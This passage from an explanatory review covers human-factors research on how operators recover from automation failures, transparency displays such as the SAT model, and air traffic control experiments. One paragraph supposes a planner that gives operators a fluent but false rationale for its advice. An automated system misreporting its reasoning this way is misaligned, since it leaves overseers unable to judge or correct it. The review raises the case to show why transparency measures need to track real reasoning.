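# Transparency, consent and engagement designs as remedies for poor recovery from automation failures

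## How automation helps in routine work and hurts when it fails

Automation is the use of machines, today mostly computers, to do work that people used to do. Most automated systems still have human operators, who supervise or work with the automation and have to deal with the cases it gets wrong. For example, a pilot watches over the autopilot, and a control-room engineer supervises a chemical plant that regulates itself. Laboratory research in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, suggests that operators cope worse with such cases the more of the work the automation has taken over. Transparency, consent and engagement designs are meant to reduce that effect while keeping the automation's help in routine work.

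*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which predates most of the relevant experiments, considers industrial plants whose designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person. That person must watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and both jobs depend on abilities that an idle operator loses. Manual skill fades without practice, so a former expert who takes over may set the process swinging around its target value. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that in manually controlled plants they may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to do this. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. And operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual.

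### How much the automation does

The degree of automation is how much of a task's information processing, deciding and acting the automation does. It depends on stage and level. The stage is whether the automation helps with gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. The level is how much of the work at that stage the automation takes from the person. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) illustrates both with a cockpit aid for avoiding collisions. At the stage of assessing the situation, a low-level aid displays all nearby aircraft, while a high-level aid displays only the one most likely to be a threat. At the deciding stage, a low-level aid offers options, such as climbing or turning left, while a high-level aid picks one and sometimes carries it out.

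The degree of automation is higher at a later stage or a higher level. The scale is only ordinal, and it cannot rank an aid that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a late stage.

Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation is correct, so an aid that gives the right answer in 90 cases out of 100 has a reliability of 90 per cent. The remaining cases are failures. Besides broken hardware and faulty software, Wickens counts cases in which the automation acts in ways its operator does not expect, and cites the automation-related crashes of the Boeing 737 Max.

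Experiments separate routine trials, in which the automation is correct, from failure trials. Researchers are especially interested in the first failure after a run of correct trials, because the operator has no recent reason to expect it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish two forms of first failure in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. The automation may give wrong advice, which can lead the operator to take a wrong action, or it may give no advice, which leaves an operator who has stopped checking with no prompt to act.

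### A robotic arm with the wrong coordinates

An experiment on a simulated robotic arm shows this pattern in a single task. Astronauts on the International Space Station use such arms for repairs, docking and assembly, and the work is hard. *Automation for Human-Robotic Interaction* (Sebok, Wickens and Gacy, 2011) describes the NASA training simulator used in this line of research. An operator uses two hand controllers to move a six-jointed arm through a virtual room, steering around tables. The operator can choose from seven camera positions but see only three views at once, and the arm often appears to move on the screen in a different direction from the control.

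Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) asked 36 people to play the part of a payload specialist and fly the arm to a series of targets. Wickens describes three versions of the steering task:

- **Manual control.** The operator received the target coordinates and flew the arm unaided.
- **Guidance line.** An orange line on the display showed the path to follow, so the operator could see any deviation from it but still did the flying.
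- **Autopilot.** The automation flew the arm along the orange line while the operator watched.

Participants first practised for several hours with automation that made no errors, then completed seven experimental trials. In the first six, the coordinates were correct, and the researchers recorded how accurately the arm kept to its path and how long the mission took. On trial 7 the coordinates were wrong. In the manual condition the operator received the wrong numbers, in the guidance condition the orange line pointed the wrong way, and in the autopilot condition the automation followed that line. The faulty path led into the table, and the alarm for nearby hazards failed on the same trial. The researchers then counted how often the arm hit the table or entered a no-fly zone.

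On the routine trials, each step up in automation made performance faster and more accurate and lowered workload. On trial 7, however, operators with the autopilot did markedly worse than the others, while those with the guidance line did only minimally worse than those using manual control, according to Wickens's summary. Li and colleagues concluded that a medium stage of automation seemed preferable for this task. The failure-recovery penalty is the worse human response to an automation failure that tends to accompany a higher degree of automation. Wickens and others call the combination of better routine performance and worse failure recovery the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

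Each participant can be surprised this way only once, so trial 7 yields one observation per person. Losing the hazard alarm also made the failure harsher than an ordinary fault. But all three conditions lost the alarm, so its absence alone cannot explain why the autopilot operators did worst.

### What changes in the operator

Workload is the mental effort a task demands. The best-known measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate the mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration of a task they have just done, along with their own performance. Researchers also infer workload from eye movements, or from how well a person does a second task at the same time. One of the main reasons to automate is to lower workload, which frees the operator for other things.

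Automation reduces operators' situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Researchers commonly test it by questioning people in the middle of a simulation, for instance about the relative altitude of a particular aircraft. Wickens traces poor responses to failure to three losses. Operators look less at a process that automation is handling, and so fail to notice that something is wrong. They understand its state less well, partly because people remember what they have done themselves better than what they have watched (the generation effect). Over months or years, their manual skills also decay. An experiment that lasts a few hours can capture the first two losses but hardly the third, so laboratory results may understate how poorly operators respond to failures after relying on an autopilot for a decade.

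The robotic-arm project gave some support to the account based on noticing. The research team built a computer model in which operators look most often at displays that stand out, lie close to the current point of gaze, change often and matter to the task. When an autopilot is flying smoothly, the displays change little and the operator has little reason to expect trouble, so the model predicts fewer glances at the displays that would reveal an error. Sebok, Wickens and colleagues report in *MIDAS-FAST* a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and observed probability of detecting an automation failure. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a high correlation is easy to reach with only three conditions.

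### The evidence from 18 experiments

To test how general the penalty is, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, in fields including aviation and process control. Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the team ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and again by result, treating conditions as tied where the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings. A tau of +1 means that the result rises with every step up in automation, −1 that it falls with every step, and 0 that there is no consistent relation.

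| Measure | Experiments | Mean tau | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on routine trials | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on a second task, routine trials | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

All five results point in the expected direction, but some are better supported than others. The team used one-sided tests, reasoning that theory had predicted each direction in advance. If the p-values are doubled to make the tests two-sided, only the routine benefit stays below the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the method may have missed real differences, because rank orders discard information about the size of effects. Individual experiments also disagreed. Two of the 12 that measured rated workload found that it rose steeply with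 more automation, perhaps because the automation created new work.

The analysis counts as failures only cases in which the automation broke down completely and the operator had to resume the task by hand. It treats errors in which people followed wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness. The robotic-arm experiment, unpublished at the time, was included on this basis and showed the strongest negative link between automation and situation awareness of all the studies. The finding on situation awareness therefore partly repeats the finding on failures, and it gives only limited support to the idea that lost awareness causes the penalty. Wickens himself calls the effect on situation awareness weak and warns that the correlation does not establish a cause.

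Onnasch and colleagues also asked at what point on the scale of automation the problems begin. They examined six experiments comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that helps to select or carry out an action. In these experiments the trade-off was much steeper, with a mean tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure deserves caution because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −0.82 and −1.

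The robotic arm fits the same boundary, since the guidance line informs the operator and the autopilot acts. Onnasch and colleagues recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failures is a serious concern. They do not endorse medium automation as an optimum, because they found no degree of automation below which the benefits come without some loss when the automation fails. Their advice is compatible with Li and colleagues' preference for a medium stage if that loss is small below the boundary and large above it.

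These results may not generalize widely because students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments and only three experiments used experts. Researchers still dispute whether the penalty appears in realistic process-control work.

### Judging advice that is sometimes wrong

A first failure tests whether an operator catches a rare, unexpected error. Much automation errs more often, and its operators receive a stream of recommendations, some of them wrong. Researchers sort each response into one of four categories: accepting correct advice (a hit), rejecting wrong advice (a correct rejection), accepting wrong advice (misuse), or rejecting correct advice (disuse).

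Suppose that three air traffic controllers each receive 100 recommendations from an aid with a reliability of 80 per cent:

| Controller | Hits (of 80) | Disuse (of 80) | Correct rejections (of 20) | Misuse (of 20) | Correct responses (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 85 |
| C | 56 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 74 |

Controller A accepts everything, catches no errors and still responds correctly 80 times. Controller C catches almost every error but does worse overall, because C rejects so much good advice. These cases differ in sensitivity, which is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and bias, which is how inclined a person is to accept advice whatever its quality. B and C have about the same sensitivity, but C is more inclined to reject advice, and A shows no sensitivity at all. If a new display made B respond like C, the number of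 errors caught would rise from 15 to 18. A researcher who counted only caught errors would report an improvement, although the display had made the controller warier and no better at judging advice.

### Two families of remedy

Each suspected cause of the penalty suggests a remedy. If operators fail because they cannot see what the automation is doing or why, designers can show them the data it works from, its reasons, its next intended step or its confidence in its answer. If operators fail because they have stopped choosing and acting, designers can require their approval before the automation acts or leave part of the task to them. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the type of display affected the penalty across their 18 experiments, but they thought there were too few studies to rule out an effect. None of those experiments had set out to compare the same automation with and without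 a fuller view of its workings.

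## What automation can show an operator about itself

Transparency means showing the operator what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Experiments on it compare the same automation with and without a fuller view of its workings. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. In this literature, an agent is a robot or computer program that pursues goals with some independence.

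*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) defines transparency instead as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intentions. On this view, the claim that transparency improves situation awareness is partly true by definition. If transparency is a feature of the display, researchers can change the display and measure whether operators understand more. A display can then be transparent even if the operator never looks at it, as may happen when operators have stopped checking.

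### Seeing through and seeing into

The word "transparency" has two almost opposite senses, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". In the "seeing-through" sense, automation is transparent when the operator does not notice it, like a clean window. Someone who controls a distant robot with little delay, good feedback and an immersive display may feel that they are handling the remote objects directly. With such a design, an astronaut steering a robotic arm would not think about its six joints.

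Transparency in the "seeing-into" sense makes automation more noticeable because the display reveals its workings. This can conflict with making the automation easy to see through. An autopilot that silently corrects for a growing fault is easy to see through but hard to see into, and its pilot may learn of the fault only when the autopilot can no longer compensate. Proposals to reduce the failure-recovery penalty rely on seeing into the automation.

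### Three levels of information

Chen and colleagues organize this information in the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. They borrow its structure from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, so the three levels supply information for noticing, understanding and anticipating in turn:

- **Level 1: goals and actions.** The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
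- **Level 2: reasoning.** Why the agent proposes those actions, including the constraints and opportunities it took into account.
- **Level 3: projected outcomes and uncertainty.** The consequences the agent predicts, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a display that covers all three levels. The display is for the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for foot soldiers and finds its own way to a rally point. Level 1 shows a soldier the mule's location, its goal, its remaining resources, what it has detected around it and its estimate of what the squad is doing. If the mule turns off the direct route, this information alone may not be enough for the soldier to tell a sensible detour from a fault.

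Level 2 adds an icon for the "motivator" that weighs most in the mule's choice, such as saving time or conserving resources, so the soldier can see the main reason it turned. Level 3 adds the mule's predicted resource use and arrival time. If the squad needs its supplies sooner, the soldier has a reason to intervene. One version of the display also marks uncertainty with halos around the icons for things the mule has detected.

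Chen and colleagues point out that a display need not include every level to be useful, even though understanding a situation requires perceiving it first. An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, not the reasoning.

The boundaries between levels are also not sharp. Chen and colleagues list past performance under both reasoning and projected outcomes. They place uncertainty at level 3, but the mule's halos show uncertainty about its current detections, which are level 1 information.

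### Lyons's model and the older idea of observability

*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) had already proposed a broader account of transparency for robots. Its "robot-to-human" transparency covers four kinds of information, which Lyons calls models. The intentional model covers why people built the robot and the general principles by which it behaves, including whether it may ever override a human order. The task model covers its current goal, progress, abilities and errors. The analytical model covers how it makes decisions, and the environment model covers the information it has about terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

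Lyons illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot. An operator who thinks the robot is returning to base, rather than checking a victim for signs of life, will suspect a fault. With the analytical model, the operator knows that the robot finds emergency zones by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors, and so can take over the navigation after learning that someone has compromised the sensors.

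Much of Lyons's framework fits the SAT model, since its task model resembles level 1 and its analytical model resembles level 2. But Lyons includes lasting facts about the machine, such as its purpose, while the SAT model mostly describes what the agent is doing and deciding at a given moment. The SAT model also has a separate level for prediction, which has no direct counterpart in Lyons.

Lyons also describes transparency in the other direction, which he calls "robot-of-human". The robot displays what it has registered about the person, such as who is responsible for which task and whether the operator seems tired or overloaded. The 2018 paper extends the SAT model in a similar way, with human and agent each sharing goals, reasoning and projections. Showing the division of labour seems most relevant to recovery from failures, because operators cannot take up a task without knowing it has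 become theirs.

Observability is an older and simpler idea. As van de Merwe and colleagues summarize it, Christoffersen and Woods argued that feedback about events and changes in an agent's state lets people anticipate what comes next and quickly recognize abnormal patterns. The automation does not have to give reasons. For example, an experienced operator may spot a slow leak from a graph of a pump's output over the past hour. The operators Bainbridge described wanted the same kind of knowledge when they came in early to learn how their plant was running.

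Some accounts, such as *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, pair observability with predictability. Others add directability, the operator's ability to redirect the automation. Directability concerns what operators can do rather than what they can see, so it belongs with the remedies that keep them involved in decisions and actions.

### Six kinds of content

Across these models, a display can contain at least six kinds of information. Chen and colleagues discuss interfaces for software that plans the movements of unmanned vehicles, and most of their examples fit the list:

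| Content | Example for a vehicle planner | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input data | Sensor feeds and weather reports | 1 |
| Intent | A dashed line along the proposed route | 1 |
| Reasoning | Larger icons for vehicles that can arrive sooner, to explain why the planner chose one | 2 |
| Projected outcome | A timeline of when each vehicle would finish | 3 |
| Confidence | An estimated probability, with a range around it | 3 |
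| Past reliability | A record of how often earlier plans worked | 2 or 3 |

Past reliability and confidence are easy to confuse. Past reliability is how often an automated aid has been right over many cases, whereas confidence is the aid's estimate of how likely it is to be right in the current case. An aid with a reliability of 90 per cent may have a confidence close to 100 per cent in one case and close to chance in the next.

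Context-dependent reliability, which varies predictably with conditions, lies between the two. Chen and colleagues describe a scheduling aid by Rovira and colleagues that coloured each source of information green, yellow or red according to factors such as sensor quality and the age of the data. The operator could therefore see which parts of a recommendation rested on weak information.

### Displays and training

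According to Lyons, a robot's interface and the operator's training can both make the robot transparent. Training suits facts that hold across many cases, such as the robot's purpose, its method of analysis and the conditions in which it performs badly, while a live display suits facts about the present case. For example, an operator may learn in training that the robot's sensors work less well at high altitude, but needs the display to know that the robot has just climbed to avoid a threat.

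Training also affects what an operator can get from a display. Chen and colleagues note that an increase in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, although the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1, and they recommend special training for reading such figures. Lyons advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot only briefly, since a deep understanding of the system could change how people rely on it. Such studies may therefore understate how much a display would help trained staff, or overstate it if the display shows only what those staff already know.

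### Hard cases

When a display is difficult to classify, one useful test is whether it would change if the automation worked differently while the world stayed the same.

Raw data, such as a live weather map, reveals nothing about the automation, because it would look the same however the planner interpreted the weather. Chen and colleagues nevertheless put sensor feeds and weather reports at level 1, on the ground that operators need them to check a plan against the actual situation. Such data can help an operator catch an error without revealing anything about the automation. For example, a camera view of the table can help someone notice that their robotic arm is following the wrong path. A note that the planner used an hour-old weather report does reveal something about the automation.

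Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, distinguish transparency from the automation's output differently. Their participants chose between two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover each vehicle. Some participants also saw bar charts of scores that the system had calculated from these data. Gegoff and colleagues count the charts as transparency only when a recommendation comes with them, because the charts then explain the advice. Without a recommendation, they treat the charts as the automation's output, at a low degree of automation. This seems right for the scores alone, but one version of the charts also showed how the system had calculated each score, which reveals its workings with or without a recommendation.

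A confidence figure, such as 80 per cent next to a recommendation, depends on the automation but gives no reason for the recommendation. Whether it counts as transparency depends on the definition. Lyons cites Kim and Hinds, who equated transparency with understanding why a robot behaved unexpectedly, and a bare number would not meet that standard. He also cites Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, who focused on understanding a system's reliability, for which a number could be enough. Under the SAT model, the figure is part of level 3. Partial transparency may be the most accurate description, since an operator can use the figure to decide which cases to check but not what to check in them.

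An operator also needs to know what a displayed probability refers to. An automated planner might give a rescue plan a 40 per cent chance of success and a nearly 100 per cent chance of being the best plan available. An operator who took the 40 per cent as doubt about the advice could reject the best available plan.

Automation can give operators a fluent but false rationale for its advice. Suppose a planner recommends a detour because its map wrongly marks a bridge as closed, while a separate program gives "dense fog ahead" as the reason. The operator looks out, sees fog and accepts the detour. The program would have given the same rationale if the planner had used a correct map, so the operator learns nothing from it about how the planner reached its advice. The rationale also falls outside what Chen and Lyons describe, since both refer to the reasoning that actually produced the decision.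 A questionnaire asking operators whether they understood the planner might not distinguish a false rationale from a true one.

Gegoff and colleagues' more detailed charts let participants find the system's mistakes by comparing the chart with the map. When the system overlooked a relevant factor, such as traffic on the route, the chart had no symbol for it. When the system miscalculated a factor's effect, the chart showed the wrong amount. An honest rationale can leave things out, as every readable explanation does, but it must not replace the real reason with another. In many experiments, the researchers simulate the agent and control both its advice and its reasons, so a mismatch arises only if they build one in.

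### Why studies are hard to compare

Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used the SAT model, and one used Lyons's. Sharing a model has not made the displays alike. Selkowitz and colleagues tested versions of the mule's display. Wright and colleagues studied RoboLeader, an agent that recommends route changes for a convoy. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, students judged an agent's plans for using unmanned vehicles, and Stowers and colleagues later repeated it with small changes to the interface. Their conditions compare as follows with those of Gegoff and colleagues:

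| Experiment | Least information | Most information |
|---|---|---|
| Selkowitz and colleagues | The mule's state, goal and resources | Adds its main motivator, projections and uncertainty |
| Wright and colleagues | A notice recommending a new route | Adds the reason and the age of the information |
| Mercado and colleagues | The basic plan | Adds reasoning and projections, including uncertainty |
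| Stowers and colleagues | The plan and the reasoning | Adds projections and uncertainty |
| Gegoff and colleagues | No calculated scores | Adds the scores and how the system calculated them |

The studies start from different baselines, so a gain from "more transparency" means different things in different rows. Stowers and colleagues gave every participant the agent's reasoning, so they could not measure what reasoning adds. Wright and colleagues' "high transparency" condition contained no forecast. Gegoff and colleagues modelled their fullest display on level 3, but much of the added information showed how each score was worked out, which others would call reasoning. Even Chen and colleagues classify a plan's projected fuel use as level 2 for the vehicle planner but the mule's projected resource use as level 3.

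The experiments by Selkowitz, Mercado and Stowers and their colleagues also add each level on top of the previous ones. A fuller display differs from a sparser one in both the kind and the amount of information, so a bad result may come from clutter rather than from the content of the last level. None of the three experiments included a display with levels 1 and 3 but not 2, which Chen and colleagues suggest for operators in a hurry. Bhaskara reviewed five such experiments and found no clear answer on how much information operators should see, or what kind.

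Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, distinguish automation of single components in a complex system from automation that acts as an agent. They think transparency may help operators considerably with component automation, but warn designers not to assume the same of agents.

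## The argument that transparency reduces failure costs for free

Wickens argues that a display showing how the automation works can reduce the harm from failures without reducing the benefits of automation in routine work. He calls this a "free lunch". He contrasts it with lowering the degree of automation, for example by giving operators a guidance line instead of an autopilot. Operators who still make decisions and carry them out cope better when the automation fails, but they lose some of its speed, accuracy and saved effort.

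Written out in full, the argument for the free lunch has five premises:

1. Operators respond worse to failures as the degree of automation rises.
2. They respond worse because they have lost situation awareness.
3. A display can restore that awareness even if the operator does not choose or act.
4. Operators look at the display during routine work, before anything has gone wrong.
5. Reading the display takes less effort than the automation saves.

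As evidence, Wickens's *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* cites a review of 15 studies, in which transparency reduced the cost of failures in 12 and increased it in none. This count does not show why the cost fell or whether routine work became slower or harder.

### The penalty outside the laboratory

The 18 experiments described earlier support the first premise, but researchers dispute whether it holds in realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed crews carrying out procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied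 that a plant valve had failed while the computerized procedure system assisting the crews kept working. They also objected that the study had no measure of routine performance, that its awareness test asked which plant parameters mattered rather than what their values were, and that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings of how far the automation left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern. The objection about the valve is the most serious, because an aid that keeps working may well make a plant fault easier to manage. But crews have to manage plant faults too, so the result still matters to designers. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can reliably deduce performance in complex systems from general models. Wickens and colleagues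 accept that the question remains open for real work settings.

A more recent laboratory experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), partly supports the first premise. In it, 204 students had to keep aircraft apart in a simulated airspace. For half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by ordering one aircraft to climb, while for the others it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. In both conditions it missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, although they caught about as many. However, students with the lower degree more often intervened against aircraft that would have passed each other safely.

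### Lost awareness as the cause

The evidence for the second premise is weak and correlational, as Wickens acknowledges. Of the 11 experiments in the 2014 analysis that measured awareness, five found that it fell as automation increased, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

The correlation could have other explanations. Inattention, for example, could make an operator both answer questions about the situation badly and miss a failure. The nuclear crews' results also cast doubt on a causal link, because their situation awareness rose with more automation but their performance after failures did not improve. This is weak evidence, though, if Wickens and colleagues are right about the awareness test.

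Experiments on transparency can test the second premise because they change what operators can see while holding the degree of automation constant. If awareness and failure response improve together, lost awareness becomes a more plausible cause of poor recovery. But a display may also help operators respond to a failure without improving their awareness beforehand. Wickens cites as support an experiment that gave air traffic controllers a side view of aircraft altitudes. If that view shows that a recommended climb leads into another aircraft, a controller can reject the advice without having kept track of the traffic.

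### Seeing in place of doing

The third premise conflicts with the generation effect, people's better memory for what they have done themselves, because operators who are given a display still only watch. Wickens and his co-authors used this effect in the 2014 analysis to explain why the penalty grew so steeply once automation began to choose actions. In their explanation, operators stay aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, but not when they only watch.

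However, the generation effect concerns memory, and a display can reduce the need for memory. An operator need not remember whether a valve is open if the screen shows it. This defence of transparency works only if the screen shows the right fact at the right moment and does not share the automation's error. In the robotic-arm experiment, a diagram drawn from the wrong coordinates would have shown a path to the wrong place, and only information from another source, such as the camera views, could have exposed the mistake. Wickens counts a clear view of the raw data as transparency for this reason. A success with raw data therefore supports his argument, but it does not show that explaining the automation's reasoning would work as well.

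A display also cannot restore a skill that has faded. An operator who sees that the arm is heading for the table still has to steer it away by hand. Short experiments cannot measure this loss of skill, so their results could support the argument even if it does not hold for operators who have relied on an autopilot for years.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* proposes that transparency might reduce skill loss by helping people learn the decision task while they use the automation. This is plausible for judgement, since someone who reads the reasons for hundreds of recommendations may learn which facts matter. It is much less plausible for manual control, which people learn through practice.

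### Attention during routine work

Even a good display helps only if operators look at it, and they may not. In the computer model from the robotic-arm project, people rarely look at displays that change little and sit at the edge of view, even when they value the information.

A panel that shows the reasons for the automation's actions could easily become such a display. While the automation is correct, the panel confirms what the operator already assumes, so the operator has less and less reason to expect anything new from it. Designers can counter this by building the information into the display that operators already use, so that they don't have to look elsewhere, or by making unusual values stand out.

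Looking at the display may not be enough either. In the robotic-arm experiment, people flew the arm into hazards more often than the model had predicted from their expected glances. Wickens suggests that they were looking at the display without paying attention to it.

A transparent display should help more when the automation gives a bad recommendation than when it fails to give one. A bad recommendation prompts the operator to look at the display beside it, but without a recommendation, the operator will notice the failure only if they were already monitoring the display.

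Wickens also counts training as transparency when it teaches operators, before they use the automation, how it works and in what conditions it fails. This training takes no attention during the work, but operators have to remember it when they need it. He notes that people learn more robustly from experience than from description, and he recommends letting trainees experience a failure before they face one at work.

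### The effort of reading

van de Merwe and colleagues explain why a display could either raise or lower workload. More information takes more effort to process. But an operator who has to judge the automation anyway may find that easier when the relevant facts are on the screen than when they have to be inferred. Wickens advises designers to keep displays simple so that they do not add workload or visual distraction.

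A display that took some effort to read, but less than the automation saved, would meet the fifth premise without being strictly free. Whether it was worth having would then depend on how often the automation fails and how bad a missed failure is. Suppose that operators spend one second reading the display in each of 1,000 cases, or about 17 minutes in total, and that the automation fails in one of them. If the display raises their chance of catching the failure by 50 percentage points, it is worth having when a missed failure is worse than losing about 33 minutes of work. A missed failure could be far worse than that in air traffic control, so the display would be well worth having there, but it might not be in sorting post.

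Lowering the degree of automation involves the same tradeoff, so if transparency also has drawbacks, designers have to compare the two remedies. Wickens still advises against very high degrees of automation in safety-critical systems, which suggests that he does not expect displays to fully prevent poor recovery from automation failures.

Extra workload could also harm the response the display is meant to improve. Students in the study by Griffiths and colleagues were less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed when they had recently rated their workload above their own average. The study did not manipulate workload, so heavier traffic or fatigue may explain part of the link. Workload was also only slightly lower with the higher degree of automation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Where automation saves so little effort, even a display that adds only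 a little work could cancel the saving.

### What a full test needs

To test the free lunch properly, researchers have to vary the degree of automation and the transparency of the display in the same task, then measure performance both in routine work and at a first failure. That gives eight combinations. Wickens's two experiments together cover six:

| Automation | Display | Routine work | First failure |
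|---|---|---|---|
| Lower degree | Not transparent | Robotic arm | Robotic arm |
| Lower degree | Transparent | Not tested | Not tested |
| Higher degree | Not transparent | Robotic arm, air traffic control | Robotic arm, air traffic control |
| Higher degree | Transparent | Air traffic control | Air traffic control |

The two experiments used different tasks and different people, so their results cannot be combined directly. In October 2021 Wickens said that his air traffic control work had not examined the failure of low-degree automation, and that "the full experiment remains to be done".

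The combinations with a lower degree of automation matter because a good display might help operators equally at both degrees. Suppose that 80 per cent of operators catch a first failure with low-degree automation and 50 per cent with high-degree automation, a penalty of 30 points. If a display raises these figures to 90 and 85, the penalty falls to 5 points. If it raises them to 95 and 65, the penalty is still 30 points, and a designer who cares most about failures should choose low-degree automation with the display. An experiment on high-degree automation alone would show an improvement in both cases.

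Such a test also needs many participants, since each person can experience a first failure only once. With 25 people in each of the four groups, a fall in the penalty from 30 points to 5 would have a standard error of about 16 points and would not be statistically significant. With 100 in each group, the standard error would be about 8 points and the fall would be significant.

Study size matters just as much for the routine trials, because the argument is partly that transparency makes nothing worse there. Wickens and colleagues told Jamieson and Skraaning that researchers who claim to have found no effect must show that their study could have detected one. The same standard applies to a claim that a display does no harm during routine work. Their other objections imply that the automation itself must fail during the study and that the awareness questions must cover the current state of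 the system. Researchers should also record workload during routine work, since operators could be maintaining their performance by working harder.

Later experiments have covered parts of this design. Griffiths and colleagues compared two degrees of automation without a transparent display, used repeated failures, and measured neither situation awareness nor routine conflict detection. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment that crossed two amounts of transparency with two levels of reliability, but all participants used the same kind of decision aid with some transparency. Neither experiment tested the missing combinations, and it is unclear whether anyone has since run the complete experiment.

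In Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments, transparency helped operators when single components were automated, but the benefit did not recur in the third experiment, where the automation executed procedures. If the degree of automation explains this difference, transparent displays help least where the argument that they reduce failure costs for free most depends on them. However, other differences between the experiments could also explain the result.

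## Experiments on a first or rare failure

Wickens's argument that transparency has benefits without drawbacks relies mainly on experiments in simulated air traffic control. Controllers worked with an aid that gave correct advice for several blocks of traffic and then recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought one aircraft too close to another.

### A recommended climb towards another aircraft

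Air traffic controllers have to deliver aircraft on time and prevent losses of separation, in which one aircraft enters the protected zone around another. To prevent these losses, they have to spot conflicts, where two aircraft are on course to come too close, and choose manoeuvres to resolve them. According to Wickens, aids for spotting conflicts were 70 to 80 per cent reliable in 2021 but still helped controllers, while aids for resolving conflicts were not yet in use.

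The conflict-resolution aid in these experiments recommended a manoeuvre, such as a climb, which the controller could accept or reject. It therefore had a higher degree of automation than a detection aid. Controllers could check the advice on their radar screen, but the screen shows traffic from above and gives altitude only as digits in a label beside each aircraft. To find out whether a climb is safe, a controller has to compare several labels and work out where each aircraft will be.

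Half the participants also had a vertical situation display, which shows altitude graphically. Trapsilawati and Chen, in *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and Situation Awareness*, describe a version in which the controller selected an aircraft by its call sign and the screen plotted its predicted height along its route, so controllers did not have to search through the profiles of all 60 aircraft. The display mostly presents data about the aircraft and does not explain how the aid reached its advice. However, Wickens's sketch of the display also includes the recommended manoeuvre, so a controller could see where it would take the aircraft.

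Wickens pooled two of these experiments, with 48 participants, all with air traffic control experience. After several blocks with perfect advice, the aid failed on one trial in six. On that trial, it recommended a climb that would resolve the conflict it had detected but create another with a different aircraft. A controller who accepted the climb would cause a loss of separation. The main measure was the percentage of conflicts that controllers resolved without a loss of separation.

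Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* that, in routine work, the aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7 per cent and lowered workload by 46.4 per cent compared with manual control. The vertical display also lowered workload, and it improved situation awareness. In Wickens's account of the pooled data, the display slightly improved routine performance and greatly reduced the performance loss at the first failure.

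Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, had already reported that the aid and the display benefited both novices and professionals, in lighter and heavier traffic, even when the aid was imperfect. These publications come from one line of research using the same kind of aid and display, so they are not independent confirmations.

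### What the 30 per cent refers to

Trapsilawati and colleagues report that, at the first failure, the awareness supported by the display "offset the performance decrements by 30%". The figure refers to the offsetting of a loss, presumably the drop in performance when the aid failed, and not to the share of controllers who caught the failure. It can be read in at least three ways.

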